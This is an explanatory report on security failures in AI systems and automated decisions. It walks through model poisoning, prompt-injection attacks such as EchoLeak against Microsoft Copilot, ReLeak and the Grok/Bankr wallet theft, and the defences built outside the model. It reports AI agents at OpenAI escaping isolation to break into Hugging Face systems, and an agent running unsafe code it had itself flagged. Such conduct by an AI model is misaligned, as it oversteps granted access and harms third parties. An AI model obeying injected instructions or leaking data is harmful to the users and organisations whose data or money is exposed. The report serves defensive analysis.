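# Security flaws in AI systems and automated decisions that cause large losses

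## How AI components and automated decisions cause losses

Companies, hospitals and governments use software to make decisions that people once made one at a time, such as which insurance claim to pay or which patient to see first. This software causes losses either through attacks, in which somebody manipulates it to steal or do damage, or through errors, in which it goes wrong without anybody trying to make it.

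Both attacks and errors could affect a hypothetical hospital AI assistant that reads mail from patients and clinics, looks up patient records and books treatment. In an attack, someone could send it a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward fifty patient records to an outside address, and the assistant would forward them. An error could cause harm without any criminal gaining from it. If a clinic changed the layout of its referral letters, the assistant might read the date of the last scan as the date of the next one and make dozens of wrong bookings before a receptionist noticed.

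Specialists draw a similar line between security flaws and ordinary errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI from the US standards institute NIST, excludes flaws such as plain inaccuracy. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. The distinction is less clear when an AI system breaks into another organisation's systems without being manipulated. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) discusses an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI, during internal tests with reduced safeguards, got round their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face but closer to an error for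 OpenAI, since no outsider had manipulated the agents.

### The basic terms

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers called parameters. A training procedure adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match a set of examples well enough, so nobody has to write a rule such as "a letter from cardiology is urgent". An AI component is any part of a larger system that works this way. A large language model (LLM) is a model that is trained on text and replies to text with text, code or commands. An agent, such as the hospital assistant, is an LLM connected to tools so that its output sends mail, runs code or moves money.

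An automated decision is one that software makes or in practice settles, using either a trained model or fixed rules. For example, if a clerk clicks "approve" on every booking without reading it, the software has made the decision. A system's attack surface is every point where an outsider can influence it or take data from it. A failure mode is a distinct way a system can go wrong, with or without an attacker.

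Several of the best-known losses came from software that followed fixed rules and used no trained model. They include the 2012 collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital and Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme for reclaiming welfare payments. Such software is older than AI; Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula. The royal commission on Robodebt found "a system of business rules" at the scheme's centre, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

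These cases are still relevant to AI because the losses came from repeating the same mistakes. Anton van den Hengel, who directs an AI research centre in Adelaide, argued in the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *Robodebt Needed More AI, Not Less* (2023) that automation had magnified decisions that people made. He was defending AI against blame for the scheme, but his argument also applies to AI, since a trained model used in the same way would have magnified its own mistakes. The commission observed, in a passage quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, that the coded rules stayed in place until a person changed them. If anything, AI makes mistakes harder to diagnose, because an auditor can read a written rule and explain why it is wrong but cannot do this with a model's parameters.

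### Where an attacker can get in

An AI component has the weaknesses of ordinary software and several of its own, some of which attackers can exploit long before the component is in use. Developers gather training data from the open web, where an attacker can plant documents that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden response to a chosen phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 100 planted documents were too few, but 250 were enough that a chosen phrase could disable models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

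An attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor, which endangers the many developers who build on models trained by others. Vassilev and colleagues report that further training does not always remove the backdoor. The libraries and plugins around the model carry the same risk as in any other program. An attacker who adds malicious code to a popular one can reach every system that installs it. This is why the compromise of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to LLMs, was so serious.

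Once the system is running, an attacker can manipulate it more directly through its live inputs. A patient writing to the assistant can try to override the developer's instructions, and vision models have mistaken altered stop signs for speed limit signs. Text input that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. In indirect prompt injection, attackers with no access to the system put the instructions in web pages, files or emails that the LLM retrieves. EchoLeak, for example, was an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak files.

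How much harm an AI component can cause depends on its tools and permissions. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in the list of LLM risks published by the non-profit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), describes a mail summariser whose plugin can also send mail. One malicious email can make the summariser search the inbox and forward what it finds. Outputs become dangerous when other software executes them unchecked. In an example from OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, a user asks a chat feature to delete every table in a database, the LLM writes the query, and the database runs it.

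Permissions matter for errors as much as for attacks. OWASP defines excessive agency by the damage it allows, whatever made the LLM malfunction. A forged instruction or a simple misreading can lead an LLM to delete the same folder. The usual remedy is least privilege, the rule that a component gets only the permissions its task needs. OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in its 2026 list.

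The same list shows how large the gap can be between a weakness and a realised loss, meaning money actually lost or a patient actually harmed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third time running, though it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting injection hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but a count of public cases cannot confirm it. Pustozerova and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 for a simpler explanation, that attackers prefer phishing and stolen passwords because these are cheaper and more reliable. Both explanations could be true, but the second would no longer hold if agents with wide permissions became the cheaper target.

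### Why an LLM cannot reliably tell instructions from data

When the hospital assistant handles an email, the application combines the developer's instructions, the clinic's message, and perhaps a page from the patient's record. The LLM receives them as one stream of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a likely next token from everything before it. Markers in the stream show where each text begins and who supplied it. But the markers are tokens too, and nothing in the computation forces the model to treat the words after an "outside material" marker as information rather than instructions.

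Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which a visitor typed a command into a name field and the database ran it. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the name separately, so that the database treats the name as a name even if it reads "delete everything". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same fix for LLMs, which only predict the next token and don't separate commands from values. He calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", after an old term for a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

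*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating the two. Neither rewording the prompt nor further training produced a model that separated them reliably and remained useful. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined models' internal activity and found that it tracks who the text sounds like, even when the marker that labels the speaker indicates someone else. An email that sounds like a hospital's own staff therefore gains some of the staff's authority with the model.

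How often this works depends on the model and on how many times the attacker tries. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced these, and the contestants were trying harder than most criminals do. Still, a low success rate gives limited protection, because emails cost almost nothing to send. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 200 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

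It is less clear whether the problem is permanent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences inside the model, and David C thinks that a complete fix may never come, but neither claim has been proved. Conventional models represent a word by the same list of numbers whether it appears in an instruction or in data. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes using a different list for each. Its models scored better on separating instructions from data, even without special safety training, but they are still some way from the guarantee that a database gives.

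### Failures that need no attacker

A model can be trained to predict the wrong thing. Suppose a hospital wants to see the sickest patients first but can't measure sickness directly, so it trains a model to predict how much treatment each patient will receive. Ill people who struggled to get appointments received little treatment in the past, so the model ranks them low. Its predictions of treatment may still be very accurate, so comparing them with the treatment patients actually receive will not reveal the fault.

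Drift is the loss of accuracy that occurs when the world changes after developers build a model. For example, if a new drug halves the length of a treatment, a scheduling assistant may keep reserving the old two-hour slots. Engineers usually check the record of changes first, but it is empty because nobody has touched the software.

Data that differs from the training data can cause problems from the first day. A model trained on adults will produce a booking for a child in the same format as one for an adult, often with the same apparent confidence. The clinic's new letter layout caused damage this way.

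People also respond to a model in ways that change its results. For example, once patients learn that the word "urgent" gets them an earlier appointment, they start to write it, and the word becomes a less reliable sign of urgency. The effect is stronger when a model sets prices. If its offers for houses are right on average but sometimes too high and sometimes too low, owners who know their house well will tend to accept the high offers and refuse the low ones, so the buyer overpays for the houses it gets. This may have contributed to Zillow's home-buying losses.

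Finally, staff defer to the output. A reviewer who has seen two hundred sensible suggestions stops reading the next one closely, especially if disagreeing requires a written justification and agreeing takes one click. The hospital still formally has a human check, but the software effectively decides the bookings. It is disputed how far this happened with the coverage predictions at UnitedHealth, the American health insurer.

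### A simple loss estimate

For repeated decisions, five quantities give a first estimate of the loss:

L = r × t × p × c × (1 − v)

Here r is the number of decisions per hour, t is the number of hours until somebody or something stops the system, p is the share of decisions that are wrong, c is the average cost of a wrong decision, and v is the share of that cost the organisation recovers.

In a hypothetical case, the hospital's assistant makes 200 bookings an hour for 10 hours after the fault begins, and 3% of these 2,000 bookings are wrong. Each of the 60 wrong bookings wastes $150 in staff time and equipment, but the hospital recovers 40% of that by refilling slots. Its loss is therefore 60 × $150 × 0.6 = $5,400.

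| Change | Wrong bookings | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | $5,400 |
| Error rate halved to 1.5% | 30 | $2,700 |
| Stop after 5 hours | 30 | $2,700 |
| Stop after 1 hour | 6 | $540 |
| Limit of 50 bookings an hour | 15 | $1,350 |

Halving the time reduces the loss as much as halving the error rate, because the formula multiplies the two. But to match a stop after one hour through accuracy alone, the hospital would have to cut its error rate from 3% to 0.3%, which could take months if it is possible at all. A stop control, meaning a limit or switch outside the deciding software that halts it when losses or actions exceed a bound, is usually quicker to build. Capping the rate of actions also helps because, as OWASP notes, it gives people more opportunity to notice a problem before the damage is large. However, a false alarm also halts good bookings, and a cap creates a queue.

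The quantities also depend on one another. If the hospital notices the fault only when 60 patients have complained, halving the error rate doubles the time until the sixtieth complaint, and the loss stays at $5,400. Stopping early may also raise v, because the hospital can refill a slot only before its time has passed.

The estimate leaves out rare extreme errors. Suppose that one wrong booking in 10,000 delays an urgent operation and costs $5 million. This would add $500 to the true average cost of an error, more than three times the $150 that the hospital had counted. Yet an episode with 60 wrong bookings has only about a 0.6% chance of including such a case. After a hundred such episodes the hospital would more likely than not have seen none, and its records would still support the $150 figure. The average is an even worse guide to losses from attacks, because an attacker looks for the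 action that pays him most, which may cost the hospital far more than the average error.

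## EchoLeak, an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, told Microsoft that one email from any outside address could make Copilot send some of that material to an attacker. They named the flaw EchoLeak. It allowed a zero-click attack, meaning the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

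Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Labs made the flaw public on 11 June. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the international catalogue of software flaws. Its entry in the database GCVE (2025) shows two severity scores out of 10, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. Microsoft's score is higher because it judged that an attack would reach beyond the flawed component and might let the attacker alter some data, while NIST judged that an attack would do neither.

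Researchers have demonstrated EchoLeak, but nobody has reported a criminal using it or any resulting loss. Aim Labs' own account, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had harmed no customers, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation that June. The case study *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system, which goes too far, since the only documented thefts are the researchers' own tests. However, an employee would have noticed at most a broken image, so a lack of complaints would prove little, and the evidence that no customers were harmed is mainly Microsoft's word.

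### How the email got data out

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation. When an employee asks a question, a search program first finds relevant passages in the employee's mailbox, files and Teams chats and adds them to the LLM's input. Outsiders can't ask Copilot questions, but anyone can email the employee and so place a passage where the search will find it.

The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask Copilot, and an email about one subject would come up only for questions on that subject. The researchers therefore wrote a long email with sections on many routine office topics, such as leave of absence, and repeated their instructions in each section. If the employee asked how to apply for leave, Copilot's search would probably find a section of the email along with the company's real policy.

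The instructions directed the LLM to add the most sensitive information in its input to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. A server can record the full address of every request it receives, so a request for this address would deliver the information to the attacker. A link would send the information only if the employee clicked it, so the researchers had the LLM present the address as the location of an image, which browsers request automatically. The browser would then send the information while the employee was reading about leave.

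According to Ravia, the attack could leak anything in the LLM's input, including the earlier conversation, the passages retrieved for the question and details such as the employee's name. This was less than the whole mailbox, so how much an attacker got from one email would have depended on what the employee asked. A question about a planned merger would have exposed far more than one about time off.

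### Why Microsoft's safeguards failed

Microsoft already ran incoming text through a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise prompt injection. The researchers got past it by writing their instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioning AI. Business email is full of instructions to people, so a classifier strict enough to block this email might also have blocked a lot of ordinary mail. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections for training such a classifier.

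Copilot also removed links to outside sites from its answers. But Markdown, the notation that LLMs use to format text, has several ways of writing a link or an image, and Microsoft's filter recognised only the common one. This was an ordinary programming mistake, easy to correct once pointed out.

The last barrier was a content security policy, a list of the sites a page may load images from. The attacker's server was not on the list, but a Teams service was, and that service would fetch any web address on request. The browser contacted only the approved Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's server. The researchers had earlier found a similar route through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, but it required the employee to accept an invitation first.

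Copilot normally names the sources of its answers, which might have revealed the email. The researchers therefore included an instruction in the email telling Copilot not to refer to it.

The link filter and the content security policy failed for reasons that web programmers have known for years and that had little to do with AI. The classifier's failure is harder to fix because it comes from the difficulty of separating instructions from data. A better classifier would reduce the number of malicious emails that succeed, but some would still get through.

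### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The software developer Willison (2025) describes EchoLeak as a case of the "lethal trifecta" in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a commentary with the same title as Ravia's account. The trifecta is the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Ravia proposed the term "LLM scope violation" for the attack, in which outside text makes an LLM use internal data. Willison thinks the term is unnecessary because researchers had already shown the same pattern in a dozen products.

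Taking away any one of the three would have stopped EchoLeak:

- If Copilot had no access to private data, the email could still have influenced its answer, but the web address would have contained nothing worth stealing.
- If the search had left out mail from outside the company, the instructions would never have reached the LLM. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft's patches introduced options of this kind. A company that uses them gives up some of what it bought, such as summaries of customers' complaints.
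- If the page had loaded no images or links from the LLM's answers, the secret would have appeared only on the screen of an employee who was already entitled to see it.

The third option is harder than it looks, because data can leave a system in many ways. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT called ZombieAgent, in which the attacker supplies a ready-made web address for each letter and digit. The assistant then spells out the secret by requesting the addresses one after another, so a rule against composing new addresses would not stop it. Some agents also have to send things out to be useful. The hospital assistant has to send mail, and an agent that holds a cryptocurrency wallet has to make payments, which attackers exploited to steal money in May 2026.

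Closing the way out also prevents only theft. An email could still make Copilot give an employee the wrong account number for an invoice.

### Copilot after the fix

Researchers kept finding ways to make Copilot leak data. In January 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed Reprompt, an attack that began when a user clicked a genuine Microsoft link containing the attacker's prompt. One of Copilot's safeguards against leaks applied only to the first request, so the researchers got past it by having Copilot do everything twice. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, but Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published that June, describes a one-click attack that did. That attack got round the content security policy by having Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetch the image, according to SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise*.

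Cato Networks had bought Aim Security by December 2026, when the team that found EchoLeak announced three more zero-click attacks, which it called ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how each one sent data out. One again used an image that Bing fetched. Another had Copilot create a document containing the address, and a Microsoft background service then visited that address. The last ran a program in Copilot's code interpreter and got past the interpreter's limits on network access. Microsoft fixed all three between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers.

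The ReLeak emails got past the model much as the EchoLeak email did. Cato's report, quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026), says Copilot refused a direct instruction but followed the same one when it looked like a routine business requirement.

Cato concluded that Microsoft had made too little progress, but Cato, like Varonis, sells security products and has an interest in saying so. The number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look, and Cato used AI agents to generate and test malicious prompts. Copilot may have become harder to attack even as the list of published attacks grew. Still, the 2025 fix closed particular routes of attack and left the underlying weakness in place.

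### Training models to resist

Many AI developers try to fix the weakness by training the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes the most detailed results. The table below gives some of them, including results from tests by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and the rest come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

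| Model | Test | Attempts allowed | Attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (2025) | Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Restricted coding task | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

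The fall from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is a real improvement, because both models were tested the same way. The results for Opus 4.5 are harder to compare with the later ones, because the number of attempts differs and the attacks may differ too. The two rows for Opus 4.6 show how much the results depend on the agent's task. The model resisted every attack in a narrow coding task but gave way more than half the time when it operated a whole screen.

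In the Opus 4.5 test, single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time, and 100 attempts succeeded at least once 63% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the second figure would be about 99%. Some targets evidently resist nearly every attempt and others fall quickly. Calculations that assume independence, like the one for 200 emails in the previous section, therefore probably exaggerate the danger from repeated attempts on one target. The danger remains, though, and an attacker who emails many companies will find the weak ones.

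Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with attacks succeeding up to about 2.3% of the time. Real attackers will also look for whatever the test left out, so their emails won't come from the same distribution.

For this reason researchers prefer adaptive tests, in which the attacker sees what fails and adjusts. Anthropic tested its browser agents this way, with 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards. These are shares of all attacks, so the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts could be much higher.

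Defences published by academic researchers have done badly against adaptive attackers. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested published defences against stronger adaptive attacks, as evidence that attackers keep succeeding with little extra effort. It reports the same outcome for a defence designed to detect instructions hidden in data. A defence tested only against a fixed list of old attacks may score well because the test includes no new ones.

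Other developers disclose less than Anthropic. A comparison by VentureBeat found that OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks against one type of connection, and that Google gave none for Gemini 3. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

### Enforcing rules outside the model

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats any program it runs, and enforce the rules in separate software. The paper accepts that more robust models help, but argues against relying on the model's good behaviour as the only barrier.

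Three of its principles apply to EchoLeak. Least privilege would have denied Copilot any access it didn't need for the question, such as the ability to load images from the internet while explaining a leave policy. Complete mediation requires a program to check every request, with no way to bypass it. Microsoft's content security policy checked the browser's request to Teams, but nothing checked the request that Teams then made to the attacker. Information flow control labels data, for example as "internal" or "from an outside sender", and tracks those labels as the data moves. A rule against including internal data in outside requests would have blocked the leak, whichever notation or service carried it.

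A similar gap contributed to the OpenAI incident in the previous section. The agents could not reach the internet directly, but they could use a shared service for downloading software packages, which made outside requests for them.

The paper applies its principles to eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. It finds a failure of information flow in all of them, and the table lists the other principles that the paper marks as violated. "Tamper resistance" means protecting the trusted parts of a system from changes, and "human error" means a design that leaves too much to the user's judgement. The Copilot attack is from 2024, before EchoLeak, and needed a click.

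| Attack | What the attacker made the agent do | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot | Hide private data in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | Open its file system to the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, secrets | Send out stored keys with its own tools | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Leak keys through a network lookup | Least privilege |
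| Cursor | Leak keys after reading a support ticket | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | Paste a command from a web page into a terminal | Least privilege, human error |
| ChatGPT Operator | Copy personal details to the attacker's page | Human error |
| ChatGPT memory | Store an instruction that leaked later chats | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | Rewrite its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
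| DeepSeek | Run a script that stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal tools | Print hidden codes that controlled the terminal | Complete mediation |

The table is good evidence that old security principles apply to agents. It doesn't reliably show how often each one fails, because ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one researcher, Johann Rehberger, and partly reflect what he looks for. The classification is also somewhat loose, since the table omits excessive privilege from the causes of the ChatGPT memory attack, though the paper's discussion includes it.

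These attacks would be hard to prevent in practice because somebody has to write the rules, and the right rules change with every request. A phone app does roughly the same job every day and can ask for fixed permissions, but the hospital assistant might need a patient's scan results for one task and only the calendar for the next. A developer could have another LLM write the rules or check the requests, but the paper rejects this as a complete solution because an attacker can manipulate the second LLM too.

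Information flow control also has a problem called label explosion. Once an LLM has read several texts, nobody can reliably tell which ones influenced a given sentence, so the output must carry all their labels. Suppose the hospital assistant reads a confidential record and then writes "Your appointment is on Tuesday at ten". The message inherits the label "confidential" and the system blocks it. The hospital could make an exception for dates and times sent to a patient's registered address, but it would need many such exceptions, and each could become a new way for confidential data to leak.

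In CaMeL (2025), a design that the paper discusses, a model writes a plan for the task, and a separate program carries it out while checking it against security rules. The protection depends on how good the rules are, and strict rules stop some legitimate tasks as well as attacks. For example, they can block an agent that must learn how to use a new service from its website, because the agent has to act on text that a stranger wrote.

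How much these drawbacks matter depends on the agent's job. A 2% attack success rate may be tolerable for an assistant that summarises public web pages, where a thief would gain little. It is much too high for an assistant that reads every employee's mail, and there the protection of outside rules seems worth the lost convenience.

### Whether commercial agents have improved

Most research on agent security has examined open-source software, but the agents that companies sell can be vulnerable too. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes two successful penetration tests, or authorised break-in attempts, that IBM researchers carried out on proprietary agents in 2025.

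The first agent helped programmers fix bugs reported on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone able to file a report could hide instructions in formatting that GitHub doesn't display, and the agent read them when a programmer asked it to look at the report. The developers had restricted the agent to a list of approved commands, but some of those commands could start other programs. The testers used them to take control of the machine and reach storage containing copies of other code that the agent's users had connected.

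The developers told IBM that a programmer who asked the agent to examine a report had consented to everything it then did. But the programmer couldn't see the hidden instructions. The developers had also relied on the company's existing monitoring, which didn't flag the malicious activity because it came from a trusted internal service.

The second product let customers build their own agents. When the testers asked for code that would give them remote control of the machine running the agent, the LLM identified the code as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. The machine could connect freely to the internet, and it kept some data from earlier sessions, which another customer might have found.

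Eykholt and colleagues then examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, as it stood in February 2026, to see whether things had improved. Its developers had added many protections, including isolated containers for running tools. But its main session still ran outside a container by default, with all the user's permissions, and in theory an attacker could make it rewrite its own security settings. The researchers also found the permission rules so complicated that users could easily weaken them by accident.

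In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar agents, one of them designed with security as a main goal. Several protections failed against attackers with modest abilities, and all four agents mixed trusted and untrusted text in the same LLM input. The researchers still thought established operating-system techniques could prevent many of the problems.

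Neither paper answers the question about commercial agents, because neither retested a commercial product. OpenClaw may resemble some of them, as Eykholt and colleagues argue, but a company that runs an agent on its own servers can impose limits that a program on a user's laptop lacks. Copilot offers a more direct comparison. In 2025 IBM's testers found code running with no limits on its outside connections. Copilot's code interpreter did have such limits in 2026, but the ReLeak researchers found a way past them.

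## The Grok and Bankr wallet thefts of May 2026

EchoLeak caused no known loss, but in May 2026 thieves twice took money from wallets at Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency for people who type orders such as "swap this token" in plain English. On 4 May, an attacker got Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to post an order that made Bankr send the attacker tokens worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. On 19 May, an attacker got into 14 wallets, though accounts differ on whether AI was involved.

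A payment from a cryptocurrency wallet needs a signature made with the wallet's private key, a secret number. Bankr's users don't have to sign anything, because the service obtains the signature once its bot accepts an order. No bank can reverse the payment after it goes through.

### How a chatbot came to have a wallet

Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that uses its bot, including accounts run by software. Peaster (2025), in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*, describes how Grok's wallet received money. In March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot, or DRB, and the user launched it through Bankr. Grok was treated as the token's creator, so its wallet began to receive trading fees.

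Later the same day, a user got Grok to give away about 4 ether (ETH) of those fees, worth several thousand dollars. Bankr then made its bot ignore Grok. Bankr's developer, known as 0xDeployer, said in a statement quoted by ForkLog that Grok was not designed to manage a wallet responsibly. But the fees kept coming, and the wallet soon collected another $600,000 or more. According to 0xDeployer, nobody at xAI, the company behind Grok, managed the wallet.

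### The theft of 4 May

Bankr's membership scheme gives a wallet access to more of the bot's features if it holds a certain digital token. Grok's wallet held one, which unlocked large transfers. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had sent it as a gift. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports only that the attacker found one there beforehand. If it was a gift, Bankr had a second flaw, because an outsider could expand what somebody else's wallet was able to do by sending it a token. Anyone can send a token to a wallet without asking the owner, so receiving one is not evidence that the owner wants the extra features.

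The attacker then posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained the decoded text, which named Bankr's bot and ordered a transfer. The bot treated this reply as an order from the wallet's owner and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address. He moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and his X profile disappeared within minutes of the transfer.

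The transfer is well documented because Bankr announced it and the blockchain record is public. The contents of the message are less certain because it has since been deleted. CryptoSlate reconstructed it from other people's posts, some of which mention further formatting tricks. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) uses "reportedly" or "allegedly" for nearly every step, including the gift.

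### Why Bankr obeyed Grok

The loss occurred because Bankr's software accepted a public post by Grok as authorisation to spend. Bankr blamed a prompt injection that got Grok to issue a transfer instruction. But Grok did little that was unusual when it decoded Morse code on request and posted the result, and the post could not move money by itself.

Bankr relied on checking which account an order came from. This check is weak but reasonable for most users, because normally only the owner can post from an account. It is worthless for Grok, because Grok replies to strangers all day and their messages largely determine what it posts. Bankr identified the account correctly, but its mistake was to treat the order as proof that the account's owner wanted the payment.

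Changes to Grok would have helped only partly. CryptoSlate suggests checking decoded text before Grok publishes it and removing anything that looks like a command to another program. This might have stopped the Morse code message, but an attacker could try a translation from a rare language or a poem whose last line is a command. The user who took the 4 ETH in 2025 seems to have simply asked for it.

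Bankr's flaw was much easier to fix than EchoLeak. Copilot has to read email from outsiders to be useful, but Bankr had no need to follow Grok's instructions and could have used a simple rule to ignore its replies. 0xDeployer said that an earlier version of the agent had such a rule, to stop one LLM from passing injected instructions to another, but that the developers had not carried it into a later rewrite. This is Bankr's own account, though it fits what the company announced in 2025.

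Safeguards like this are easy to lose in a rewrite because the new version can still do everything customers expect, and the missing rule makes no visible difference until somebody attacks. A simple automated test could have caught the omission by sending the new agent an order from Grok's account and checking that no payment followed.

Bankr has since added a stricter block on Grok, but it doesn't cover other chatbots on X that have a Bankr wallet and post what strangers ask for.

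### How much was lost

Estimates of the theft range from $150,000 to $200,000, and the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives the same range. BeInCrypto puts it near $174,000. The estimate depends on the price used for DRB, which is volatile. The attacker may have received less than any of these figures, because selling 3 billion tokens at once tends to push the price down.

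0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had come back. If so, the remaining loss was about $30,000 to $40,000. Some reports describe the missing 20% as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a flaw. But the DRB Task Force, a group from the token's community, calls the whole affair theft. It says the attacker offered to return the money only after the group had obtained his personal details. Giskard (2026), a firm that sells testing for AI systems, gives a similar account. A thief who had hidden his identity better could probably have kept everything, so the 80% is a poor guide to how much other victims would recover.

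It is unclear who the victim was. Grok cannot own property, and Bankr says that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. That would make the money xAI's, although xAI had not asked for the wallet. The AI Incident Database lists holders of DRB among those harmed, presumably because the sale affected the value of their tokens.

### Four controls that might have stopped it

A spending limit would have given the most protection for the least effort. Bankr's help page *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per payment and $500 per day. The DRB transfer was 300 to 400 times either limit. An attacker who kept within the daily limit would have needed at least ten months to take the same amount, and somebody would probably have noticed. Bankr presumably introduced these limits after the theft or did not apply them to Grok's wallet, since otherwise they should have blocked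 the transfer. However, a low limit also blocks large payments that the owner wants to make, and owners who raise it for convenience may forget to lower it again.

A list of permitted recipients would also have blocked the transfer, as long as the attacker could not get Grok to add him to it. Bankr offers such a list, with a waiting period, but leaves it off by default. According to the help page, the list restricts transfers, so it might not stop an attacker from getting the wallet to buy a worthless token he is selling. It also makes it harder for the owner to pay someone new.

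Whether human confirmation prevents a theft depends on where the software sends the request. If Bankr's bot had posted "Are you sure?" on X, the attacker could have got Grok to post "yes". A private request to xAI would have gone unanswered because nobody there managed the wallet, so the money would not have moved. Ordinary users do answer such requests, but they may stop reading them if they get too many, so it makes sense to require confirmation only for large or unusual payments and to show the recipient and the amount.

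Separate authentication requires proof of identity that a public post cannot supply, such as a code from the owner's phone. Grok could not have provided such a code, so the order would have failed. This control addresses Bankr's mistake most directly. It would do less to protect a user who logs in properly and then has an agent read a malicious web page, because the user has already passed the identity check when the agent receives the malicious order.

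After the theft, Bankr offered its users three new settings. Two restrict API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a service. Neither would have affected the order on 4 May, which arrived through a public reply on X. The third makes Bankr ignore orders in X replies, which would have stopped the theft. But users have to turn these settings on, and Grok's wallet had no one to do that, so it would still have had only the protection that Bankr provides by default.

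CryptoSlate argues that these checks belong in code outside the LLM, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends for agents in general. This is easier for payments than for email, because a program can compare an amount with a limit exactly.

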